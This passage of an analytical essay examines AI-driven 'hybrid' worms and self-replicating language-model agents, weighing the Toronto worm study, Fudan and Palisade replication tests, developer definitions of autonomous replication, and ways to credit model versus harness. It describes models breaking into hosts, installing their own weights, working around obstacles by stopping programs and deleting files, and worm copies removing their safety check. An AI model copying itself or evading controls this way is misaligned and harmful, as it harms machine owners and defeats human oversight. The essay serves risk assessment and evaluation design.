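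This stage of the worm is the closest the study comes to the hybrid design, in which a fixed routine handles the ordinary case and a model handles whatever the routine can't. The paper doesn't report the success rate for replication before the tools existed, or how often the tools succeeded without the model's intervention. The published 88% success rate therefore doesn't show how much the model contributed. If the tools worked unaided on 85% of the machines, the model's troubleshooting added three percentage points, but if they worked unaided on 40%, the model was responsible for more than half of the successes.

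The separate test with 32 attempts provides a little evidence. Installing the model took longer and was more delicate than starting an ordinary copy, and the model was there to troubleshoot the installation. In at least eight attempts, the worm copied itself but failed to get the model running. Troubleshooting therefore had clear limits, even on machines where the worm already had full access and nothing was working against it. The researchers blame these failures on the harness at least as much as on the model's judgement, which again implies that the human-written code needs to improve.

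### The comparisons that are missing

Removing one part and seeing what the rest can do could settle the matter, but the Toronto paper reports no such test in its main text or appendices. No run replaced the model with fixed rules or random choices, or removed the researchers' own tools. The researchers used one language model throughout, so the results do not show how the worm's reach would vary with a better or worse one.

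The nearest comparison concerns a standard toolkit of ready-made attacks that security testers use. The worm did about as well without the toolkit as with it. This is some evidence that its success came mainly from logic the model generated rather than from attacks other people had prepared. The comparison is rough, because it appears to use different groups of machines rather than the same machines under both conditions. The researchers' own tools, memory and guidance also remained in place throughout.

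In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that the Toronto study lacks, though their task was finding planted flaws in software. A system built around a model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine flaws, while the same model without the handcrafted parts found none that passed the strictest check. The Toronto worm's model, which fills an 80 GB processor, is much more capable, so the worm might lose less without its tools.

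Switching off the Toronto worm's model would not be a fair test either. The worm would stop at the first decision, because it has no rule for choosing a target's likely weakness. That would show only that it was built to depend on a model. A better test would compare the worm with the best fixed program that a competent programmer could write without knowing the network in advance. Such a program could carry attacks for all the documented flaws, try common passwords everywhere and pass on any that worked. It might do quite well on the documented flaws and badly on the rest. The study does not provide a figure for how badly, which is the evidence most needed to support the view.

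### An undefended network, and what outsiders made of it

Every host in the test network had at least one planted weakness that the worm could exploit. None ran antivirus software or any other active defence, every machine could reach every other, and nobody responded to the attack. The researchers also supplied a working login as the starting point for at least two hosts. They acknowledge most of this. They aimed to test whether the model could reason about realistic weaknesses, and they say the results do not show whether it could find a few weak machines among many well-protected ones.

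These conditions favour the model because every puzzle had a solution and the only penalty for a wrong guess was lost time. On an ordinary network, a machine may have no weakness that the model can find, and a worm that makes hundreds of model calls per target could waste days before stopping.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), one of the evaluations that the Toronto researchers say they challenge, found that AI agents had trouble telling vulnerable services from hardened ones and that every agent it tested failed against properly guarded systems. The Toronto results weaken its pessimistic assessment of attacks that run across several machines, but they don't affect the finding about guarded systems because the Toronto network was unguarded.

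Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the worm was, but several described the model's role similarly. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University told Live Science that the model "is not magically hacking the system". He said it interprets information, suggests strategies, decides which tool to try next and adjusts after a failure. Bob Hutchins, who teaches at Lipscomb University, said the intelligence lay in how quickly the worm could choose and sequence attacks on known weaknesses. Both descriptions fit the narrower version of the view, in which the model contributes judgement and most of the technical knowledge comes from elsewhere.

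In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, David Lie, a Toronto professor, said that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas this one "can learn". Lie did not work on the study, but its authors thank him for feedback, so he is not fully independent. The worm's copies did keep notes and share the passwords they had found, but the researchers' code stored and distributed both, and the model's parameters did not change as the worm spread.

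Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, was the most alarmed. He told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", meaning Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. He was impressed that a freely available model could keep searching for bugs. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, was nearly as stark in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), where he said that defending against such a worm requires a perfectly secure system. Guan and colleagues are more hopeful in the Toronto group's public summary, where they say that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm's reach.

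The doubters mostly pointed to the difference between the laboratory and a working company. Agee called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept" in a network full of easy targets, and thought that even basic monitoring could flag some of its activity. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Goldman he had no doubt that AI-driven spread was a real and growing capability, but he expected monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles in real companies to change the outcome a great deal. He added that defenders could notice such a worm moving large model files, although this will become harder as models get smaller. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet predicted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that attackers would first use AI to improve single steps of an attack, not to run a whole worm.

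A later assessment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), describes the study as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. The researchers deliberately made no attempt at concealment, so the study could provide little evidence of covert operation.

But concealment may depend partly on the model's competence. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, told The Star that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off security defences. The Toronto worm made dozens of failed attempts in each run. The network was undefended, so these failures did not stop the worm from eventually finding something that worked. If defenders had been watching, each failure would have given them another chance to notice the worm and cut off the machine it was using.

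## The view that the competence belongs to the whole system

Fixed code can't deal with an obstacle its programmer never considered, and the small model that Riegler and colleagues tested achieved little without the handcrafted system around it. One explanation is that neither part has the competence alone. Similarly, when a cyclist rides 20 miles in an hour, people don't divide the miles between the rider and the bicycle.

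The best arguments for this conclusion come from people who were not writing about malware. Herbert Simon wrote about ants, Edwin Hutchins about navy navigators, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about notebooks, and the mathematician John von Neumann about machines that build copies of themselves. Their examples only partly fit a hybrid.

### An ant on a beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle and goes round a pebble, and its path is so irregular that a friend who saw only a drawing of it might take it for a skier's. Simon thinks the path's complexity comes from the beach. The ant deals with each obstacle as it comes, and another small creature heading for the same home might well take a similar route.

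A worm can mislead an observer in the same way, by looking more resourceful than it is. Mirai broke into cameras, printers and routers with one short list of passwords, which worked because of choices the manufacturers had made. A model's varied attacks may also make it look more capable than it is, since the Toronto team had planted a weakness on every machine. Simon adds that behaviour reflects the surroundings only to the extent that the creature copes with them. Its failures reveal more about what is inside. The Toronto model misplaced quotation marks because of its own limits, not because the network was difficult.

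Simon then applied the idea to people, counting a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. If we treat a hybrid the same way, the model is the simple ant, and the stored notes, tools and instructions are all part of the beach. Unlike the ant, though, a worm takes its harness along to the next machine, and it faces administrators who repair machines to stop it.

### A navigation team that lost its equipment

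Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship. He treats the whole team as one cognitive system and argues that a group has abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually. A sailor also has very different abilities with a navigation tool than without it. People do part of the work before the ship sails by computing some of the results and designing the means of computing the rest, and a hybrid's author does much the same before release.

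A combination can also do worse than its parts. Hutchins notes that groups do not always do better than individuals, and he concluded from computer simulations of communicating groups that more communication does not always help. If a script would have paid an ordinary electricity bill correctly, asking a model first can only add mistakes.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991), an earlier paper, describes a case closer to the difficulties a hybrid faces. An important piece of navigational equipment broke down as a large ship was entering a harbour. The team tried, rather chaotically, different ways of doing the calculations and dividing them up until it settled into a stable arrangement. Much of that arrangement came about without anyone thinking it through, though it looked like something a designer might have planned. Individuals adjusted to the tasks in front of them, and a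 new division of labour existed before any of them understood it.

If competence can lie in the organisation of a group, someone who inspects the code and the model separately may miss it. But everyone on that bridge could adapt, whereas in a hybrid only the model can. The script follows fixed instructions, including those for when to call the model. AcaWiki's summary of another Hutchins paper, *The technology of team navigation*, also mentions the role of overlapping knowledge within the team. A hybrid has little such overlap, because a script can't check the answer to a question its author never foresaw. *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins's new analysis of his recordings, starts from the hypothesis that the team adapted so well partly because of how navigators use their bodies, which has no obvious equivalent in software.

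In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann guessed that living things survive a high rate of error because they can watch and reorganise themselves, and that this probably requires their parts to have considerable autonomy. He added that autonomous parts may start to work against each other. This happened on a small scale when copies of the Toronto worm removed their safety check, which is hard to describe as cooperation between the model and the code.

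### Otto's notebook and the mathematician's pencil

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a process outside the head counts as part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. This is known as the parity principle. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

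Clark and Chalmers do not extend this to every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and accepts what is in it without question. They add, less confidently, that he once consciously endorsed each entry. The harness of a model-led worm meets these conditions fairly well, since the model works from stored notes at nearly every step. A hybrid meets them less well because its script calls the model only now and then. This is more like looking something up once in a guidebook, which Clark and Chalmers would be much more reluctant to count. In a 2008 wording of the principle, quoted by the philosopher Wheeler, Clark says that the outside process is part of the thinking "for that time". This would let the model belong to the system while the script is using it.

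Two other philosophers, Adams and Aizawa, think the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their paper, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, opens with a joke that, on Clark's theory, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that an object can interact closely with a thinker without being part of the thinker, just as a nerve that makes a muscle contract is not part of the muscle. Showing that the object is part of the thinker requires an account of what makes any process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition must involve meanings that do not come from social convention, unlike the meanings of words and stop signs. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what cognition is.

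The objection has some force against claims about worms. A hybrid worm depends on electricity, a network and someone's television box to run, and if that dependence were enough for a share in the worm's competence, the power company would have a share too.

Clark (2006) replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides had largely misunderstood each other and that the charge does not undermine the case for extended minds. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think the charge raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a closely coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly its dealings with meaning. Software that runs any command its model returns, as PromptSteal did, seems far from meeting that condition.

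A simpler reply is enough for worms, because competence is a much weaker notion than thought. An engine and four wheels can together carry people at 60 miles an hour, although the wheels are not part of the engine and nothing in the car thinks. The claim that the whole hybrid can spread is of the same kind, so Adams and Aizawa's demand for a theory of cognition does not apply to it.

This view still needs a rule for what counts as part of the system. A car needs a road as well as wheels, but only the wheels count as part of the car. For a replicator, a natural rule is to count whatever the software takes with it to each new machine or sets up again there. That includes the code and the model but not the power company. The rule gives an awkward answer, though, for the Toronto worm's copies on machines without a graphics processor. These copies have no model of their own, yet they can do very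 little without one.

### What a self-copying machine needs

In the late 1940s, von Neumann explained in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* how a machine could build a copy of itself. A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes. A copier, B, duplicates the instructions without acting on them. A controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

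Von Neumann calls the combination of A, B and C "D". If D has the instructions for building D, it builds another D and gives it the same instructions, so the whole arrangement reproduces. This is not circular, because the instructions describe only D, which exists before the instructions are added. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, explains that the reproduction works because the machine both interprets its instructions to build the new machine and copies them without interpreting them.

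No single part of this arrangement can reproduce, because the instructions and the constructor each need the other. Rocha (2024), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who insisted that a code script contains only a description of a function and "not the function itself". A model's weights are likewise only a description until a computer runs them. Copying the weights file is easy to script, but getting the model to run is harder, as the Toronto worm's failed installations suggest.

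Von Neumann's scheme also helps to show how the model's role in a hybrid depends on the device. He noted that the instructions could describe an extra device, F, as well as D. The machine would then build F as well as reproducing, and an error in the part describing F would change this by-product without stopping reproduction. On devices that the worm's author expected, the model is like F, because it is copied with the worm but the worm could still make its next copy if the model were missing or faulty. On a device where only the model can work out the installation, the model belongs to A, and a fault in it ends that line of copies.

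The comparison has limits. Von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir of plentiful ready-made parts, and in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* he acknowledged that this assumption left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. He meant the question of how nature makes such parts, whereas a worm has to get hold of machines that belong to other people. His constructor could also build any machine described to it, an ability that a passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls "absurdly overkill" for mere self-replication and that Morris's worm did not need.

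Von Neumann pointed out that his instructions describe the new machine completely, whereas a natural gene probably contains only general cues. PromptLock's plain-English task descriptions were also cues, since they specified an attack only when combined with a model that could write the missing code.

### Three tests of where competence lies

To get evidence rather than analogies, researchers can remove a part, replace it with a weaker or stronger one, or put the whole system in different surroundings.

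Removing a part shows whether the rest of the system can work without it. Clark and Chalmers rely on this when they say that taking away an external aid lowers a person's competence just as taking away part of the brain would. But a drop in performance does not show that the missing part had any skill. Unplugging a computer's power cable stops everything running on it, though the cable has no skill. Removal can also hide a part's contribution when either of two parts can do the same job, because removing only one changes nothing and makes it look useless. PromptLock's hand-written fallback routine was a backup of this kind.

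Substituting a component is often a fairer test than removing it, because the system still has something in every position. Simon's suggestion that another small creature would follow the ant's path is a thought experiment of this kind. If the path stays the same, the ant's particular abilities explain little of it. *Incalmo* compared models of different sizes, which was a practical version of the same test.

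A substitution test measures how much the result changes with the quality of a part, within the range tested, but not how much the system needs that part. A plant that has enough water won't grow faster with more, but it still needs water. The parts may also have been designed for each other. A harness built around one model's weaknesses may hold back a better model, which would then seem to add nothing.

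Von Neumann argued that it is "meaningless to say that an automaton is good or bad" without saying where it operates, just as it is meaningless to ask how well a human survives without saying whether the human is on land or at the bottom of the ocean. Varying the surroundings shows how far a system's competence extends, but it can't show on its own which part is responsible. If a hybrid fails on a new kind of device, the model may be bad, or the script may never have called it. To find out, the tester has to remove or substitute parts in each setting. The tester's choice of settings can also favour one part over the other.

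### Dividing the credit

Combining removal with a change of surroundings produces a set of success rates. The Shapley value is a standard way to turn these rates into credit for each part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. A part's Shapley value is the average improvement in the result when that part is added, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added one at a time.

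The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of attempts in which a hybrid makes a working copy, and the rate with neither the fixed code nor the model is assumed to be zero.

| Setting | Code alone | Model alone | Both | Credit to code | Credit to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40% | 5% | 60% | 47.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Changed | 0% | 5% | 30% | 12.5 points | 17.5 points |

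In the familiar setting, the code contributes 40 points if it is added first and 55 if it is added after the model, which averages to a credit of 47.5. The model contributes 5 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, which averages to 12.5. The two credits sum to 60. In the changed setting, the code contributes nothing if it is added first and 25 points if it is added second, so its credit is 12.5. The model contributes 5 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its credit is 17.5.

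The software is identical in both rows, but most of the credit goes to the code in the familiar setting and to the model in the other. Across attempts in both settings, the code gets more credit overall as long as more than one attempt in eight takes place in the familiar one. A description of a hybrid's competence is therefore incomplete unless it says where the software runs, because the setting can change which part gets most of the credit.

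Measuring each part's contribution by simply removing it would have given more confusing results. In the familiar setting, removing the code lowers performance by 55 points and removing the model lowers it by 20. The total of 75 points is more than the whole system achieved, because this method counts twice whatever the parts achieve jointly. Shapley's method counts it once and divides it equally between them.

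This joint achievement is the best numerical evidence for crediting the whole system. In the changed setting, the code alone scores 0 and the model alone scores 5, so 25 of the 30 points appear only when the two work together. Splitting those 25 points equally between them is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The rule's result also depends on how the analyst counts the parts. Suppose the code consists of scripted routines and a harness, and the 25 joint points appear only when both are present along with the model. If the analyst counts the routines and the harness separately, three parts share the 25 points and get about 8.3 each. The model's credit falls to 13.3, while the two pieces of code get 16.7 between them. In the changed setting, the code now gets more credit than the model, although the software and its success rates are the same.

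### Who acts, and who answers for it

This kind of credit measures a component's causal contribution, not whether it has goals. A dishwasher does nearly all the work of washing up, but the person who started it is the one who wanted clean plates. Similarly, a script that performs 99 of a hybrid's 100 actions has no goals of its own in any ordinary sense. The model may be a better candidate for an agent, even where it is credited with only 12.5 points, because it can work towards a goal in its instructions and revise a plan that fails. Success rates cannot settle whether these abilities are enough to make it an agent.

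Clark and Chalmers suggest that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of a person and a notebook. One might say the same of an operator and a worm that the operator directs every day. But an author who no longer consults the worm, and perhaps can't reach it, does not meet the conditions that made the notebook part of Otto.

Authors remain responsible for what their software does after they release it. Someone who sets a trap in a wood and moves abroad is responsible if a walker steps in it a year later. Even if Daniel Kaye never meant to knock the German routers offline, he released the program that did it. The same reasoning applies to the steps a hybrid leaves to its model. The author did not choose what the model does at such a step, but did choose to leave the step open and release the software. How much blame the author deserves presumably depends on what they could have foreseen,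 and a model's actions are harder to foresee than a script's.

Causal contribution is also a poor guide to blame in other ways. The developer of an open-weight model may have contributed more to a worm's abilities than the worm's author did, without knowing the worm existed. The owner of a hijacked television box supplies electricity and hardware but is a victim of the worm. Unlike Shapley's credits, blame needn't add up to a fixed total, so two people who write and release a worm together can each be fully responsible for it. If the police arrest them both the next day, they are still responsible for the copies it makes a year later, though they no longer help make those copies and may be unable to stop them.

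## Whether this counts as autonomous replication

If a hybrid keeps spreading after the police arrest its authors, it might count as autonomous in everyday speech, because nobody is in charge of it any more. But nobody was directing the Morris worm in 1988 either, and few people would call it an autonomous AI. Researchers who test AI systems for the ability to replicate therefore require more than unattended copying, though they disagree about how much more.

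### The original definition

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. By their definition, a system has this ability to the extent that it can do all four of these things autonomously:

- earn money, whether by freelancing or by crime
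- turn its money or other resources into extra computing power
- set up its weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

A system can count as replicating autonomously without stealing its own weights or escaping from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked the weights. This suits a hybrid, because the weights of its open-weight model are already public.

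The definition also treats the harness as part of what replicates, so human-written code does not disqualify a system. "Autonomously" could mean that no person helps while the system is running, or that the system works out for itself what to do. A script that sends invoices and collects payments is autonomous only in the first sense.

If that is all the word means, fixed code could meet most of the first three requirements, apart from improving itself, and part of the fourth, adaptation. Morris's worm, for example, had several ways into a machine, so it could try another when one failed. But Kinniment and colleagues mean adaptation to "novel challenges", which a list written in advance can't cover. This kind of adaptation therefore separates an ordinary worm from a candidate for ARA, and in a hybrid it has to come from the model.

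### What AI developers look for

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines ARA as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A worm that did everything else on the list but caused only a few million dollars in damage would not meet this definition.

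Under this definition, a hybrid could qualify even though its author told it to spread, because the system does not need to act on its own initiative. However, it must qualify without relying on abilities that OpenAI tracks under other headings, such as cybersecurity. A hybrid that breaks into machines might therefore fall outside the definition, and OpenAI would assess it as a cybersecurity risk instead. One that rented its servers would be a clearer case of ARA.

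ARA alone does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability in a "tracked" category. It also has "research" categories, which OpenAI studies in case they become more serious. The April 2025 version made ARA a research category. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, explains that research categories do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it with 2021 tools and no frontier AI. Worms existed long before 2021, so a hybrid meets this criterion only if its model makes possible something that older tools did not.

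In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed to fail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication. Hybrids lend his objection some support, because a threat model built around a very capable agent would miss them. The framework's wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

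Anthropic has also given replication less weight over time, according to Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company changed it to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. The warning that Anthropic published in October 2026 is consistent with these changes, because it was largely about other developers' open-weight models, which a threshold for Anthropic's own models would not cover.

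Google DeepMind has tested its models for what it calls self-proliferation, which is a weaker commitment than withholding a model that is capable of it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes self-replication as a core part of the self-proliferation threat model, along with surviving autonomously and maintaining a network of agents.

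Some international statements use human permission as the criterion instead. Pan and colleagues quote the ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which lists replication "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks. They also quote a statement by Yoshua Bengio and others that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A hybrid's author approves every copy in advance, but the owners of the hijacked machines have not agreed to any of them. If the author's approval were enough, these statements would not cover a worm that someone released on purpose, which is presumably not what the signatories intended.

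### Three kinds of independence

These definitions disagree partly because "autonomous" can mean independent of an operator, of the author's earlier work, or of outside services.

A system is independent of an operator if nobody directs or updates it while it runs. Morris's worm was independent in this sense, but Mirai was not, because people updated and controlled it throughout.

A system is independent of its author's earlier work if it finds solutions nobody has stored in it. Neither worm could do this. No language model is completely independent in this sense either, because people trained it and its weights hold much of what they knew. A more usable standard is whether anyone had already worked out how to get past the particular obstacle. By that standard, a model that diagnoses a failed installation acts independently of the worm's author, even if its training data included thousands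 of software manuals.

A system is independent of outside services if no company can stop it by closing an account. PromptFlux failed this test, since Google could disable the accounts behind it. An open-weight model running on a captured machine passes. A hybrid that rents its servers is in between, because one hosting company can close its account but others may still host it.

Once released, a hybrid can be fully independent of its operator and still depend heavily on what its author scripted. More scripting makes its success weaker evidence that it can find solutions itself.

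### Applying the definitions to the hybrid

The table applies three definitions to the six functions a self-sustaining replicator must perform. "A script can pass" assumes that autonomy requires only that no human helps at run time.

| Function | ARA, Kinniment and colleagues | ARA, OpenAI | Self-replication, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | Part of obtaining computing power; a script can pass | Part of replicating; a script can pass | Not required: the system already has access to one |
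| Gain the ability to run there | Part of obtaining computing power; a script can pass | A script can pass, but a break-in may count as cybersecurity instead | Required only where the system has been granted access |
| Set up its software | A script can install it; the system must also improve itself | A script can pass | The AI system must work out the plan itself |
| Continue from the new copy | Not stated separately | Part of surviving and replicating; a script can pass | The copy must run without the original and have the same abilities |
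| Cover its costs | Must make money; a script can pass | Must acquire resources; a script can pass | Not required |
| Survive removal | Must replace a failing strategy; a script can pass only where its author foresaw the failure | Must survive and resist shutdown; a script can pass | Not required |

The three definitions differ most over setting up the software. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functionality, on a device it can access, and they require the system to work out the detailed plan itself. A hybrid fails this last condition on a device its author expected, because it installs itself by script, though it may still meet the other two definitions' requirements for this step. It meets the condition on an unfamiliar device, where its model has to work out the installation.

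Without the condition about planning, the definition would be too broad. If someone attached a language model to Morris's worm, and the worm copied the model to each new machine and started it there but never used it, that would qualify as an AI system making a running copy of itself. But the condition also excludes any hybrid whose script does the copying, even if the model keeps the hybrid going when the script fails. A better test would be whether the model lets the software reach machines or get past obstacles that it otherwise couldn't.

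A hybrid on hijacked machines needs no money and may never earn any, so it would fail the first requirement set by Kinniment and colleagues, that an agent cover its costs. Their definition suits agents that buy computing power more than those that steal it. But because they define ARA as a matter of degree, a hybrid can still score highly on the other requirements.

Whether a hybrid counts as autonomous replication depends on the definition. It can replicate without an operator, but it adapts only at its open steps, and only when its code detects that it needs the model. It would be a partial case of ARA under the original definition, while OpenAI's classification would depend on how it spreads and how much harm it does.

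### Self-replication in 11 of 32 systems

The Fudan University study by Pan and colleagues shows why it matters who worked out the plan. The researchers gave 32 language models the same harness and told each to copy itself into a new container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine. Each model had ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and harness were running in the new container and answered a greeting.

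Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The 123-billion-parameter version of Mistral Large and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 were among the best, each succeeding in 70% of attempts. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which the researchers say can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three of ten attempts (30%). With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%.

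An obvious criticism is that the researchers had done much of the work. They supplied the harness, the credentials for obtaining a container, and ready-made programs for starting the model and the agent. Copying the system by hand takes only five steps, which the paper lists. A programmer could presumably have scripted those steps to work nearly every time, since the container was the same at each attempt.

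The models did not see that procedure, though. The researchers also left some necessary packages off the list of software to install, so that a model had to notice they were missing. In one run, Mistral Large guessed wrongly where to find a program it needed, read the relevant files to learn why, and searched until it found the right one. All 32 models had the same harness and programs, but 21 never succeeded, so the supplied material was not enough on its own. Success also correlated with the models' general ability, with a coefficient of 0.69.

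The researchers then made the task harder for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by removing installation tools from the target, occupying the network ports it needed, or leaving too little disk space. In at least some runs, it still copied itself by installing what was missing, stopping the programs that held the ports and deleting files to make room. A hybrid might use a script for the standard container and the model for these harder cases. These tests are therefore better evidence about a hybrid's model than the headline figure, which covers both planning and steps a programmer could easily have scripted.

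The Fudan systems showed only part of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as Kinniment and colleagues define it. They installed themselves and often tried another method when one failed, but they did not have to earn money, buy computing power or improve themselves.

### What the Palisade models copied

Palisade Research set a harder task in May 2026 by requiring its agents to break into the target before copying anything. Its results for four models depend heavily on what counts as copying oneself and on whether the figures include runs where the model refused the task.

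| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Only Qwen3.6-27B is a small model, and it ran on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. Excluding refusals is reasonable when estimating what someone could do with an open-weight model, because further training can make it less likely to refuse. The figures for all runs better describe how the models behaved as released.

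Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy itself because its weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B, whose files total about 119 GB. Opus's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it can break in and set up another model. Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own runs on the same target, so any further copying after Opus's first install would succeed at that lower rate. Under the Fudan definition this isn't self-replication, because the copy lacks the original's abilities.

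Tests of self-replication often ask an agent to install another model instead of copying itself. Kinniment and colleagues asked agents based on GPT-4 and Claude to set up a much older open-weight model, and Pan and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used a 7-billion-parameter one. These tests can show that an agent has the skill, but an agent that depends on its developer's servers is not independent of outside services.

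Palisade's researchers built each target as a website with a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and each stored login details that gave access to the whole machine. None had the defences a company would normally use. The prompt named the target, so the agent did not have to look for one, and every target had a graphics processor large enough for the copied model. The researchers acknowledge these limits and think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

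The models got less help with the copying. The smaller Qwen models used a general-purpose coding harness that nobody had tuned for the task, and they chose how to transfer and start the model. The larger Qwen used a different harness of the same kind, and Opus and GPT-5.4 used a custom one. The Qwen models also handed the copying to a second agent, while Opus and GPT-5.4 did the whole job in one session. The gap between Qwen3.6-27B's 33% and Opus's 81% therefore reflects these differences in setup as well as the difference between the models.

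In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. No one intervened after the first prompt, which each copy passed on to the next. But the researchers had arranged the route in advance by configuring each machine so that the target's name led to the next machine.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science that the result was "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". He meant to reassure people, and the description is fair. It also fits a hybrid, but it doesn't rule out ARA, because the main thing an ordinary worm lacks under the original definition is a planner that can replace a failing strategy.

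### Testing a model with and without its harness

A test that makes the model do everything may underestimate a hybrid replicator, whose author can script the routine steps. One of the 12 tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in 2023 was to make an agent's harness restart after a crash or a reboot, and all four of their agents failed it. Ordinary software had been restarting itself for decades, so a hybrid's author would have had no reason to leave that step to the model.

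Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because other people could train the model further or write a better harness. They want assessors to consider the most capable agent that anyone might build from the model. Pan and colleagues likewise think that earlier tests found little ability to self-replicate because those tests didn't draw out what the models could do.

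A very good harness can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a developer considers a success rate of 50% dangerous, and a small model scores 5% with a plain harness and 60% with one that scripts the routine steps. The model would look safe if tested only with the plain harness and dangerous if tested only with the better one. Neither result shows how much the model contributed to the 60%.

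To find that out, the tester could replace the model with simple fixed rules and keep the rest of the better harness. If the rules scored 55%, compared with 60% for the model, the model would have added only five points, and most of the danger would lie in the harness. If they scored 10%, the model would have added 50 points. A tester who published only the 60% score could be crediting the model with work done by the harness's author.

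People making different decisions need different figures. Someone defending a network needs the 60% figure, because the worm does the same damage whether its success comes from the model or the harness. A developer deciding whether to release the model's weights also needs to know how much the model adds, which is close to OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The score with the plain harness shows how much an attacker with little skill could do with the model. These are good reasons to report the results with both harnesses, the result with fixed rules, and which steps the better harness scripts.

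Palisade's researchers distinguish whether a model can replicate from whether it would try, which also needs separate tests. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models made no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. This is somewhat reassuring about a model that might act on its own initiative, but much less so about a hybrid, because the author's code can start the copying and the model may only receive a request to fix a broken installation.

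Reporting several results has drawbacks. Each test needs many runs, and testers can't know that the better harness is the best possible, so even its score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Testers also have to choose what counts as a plain harness, but they could at least agree on a standard one, which would make models comparable.

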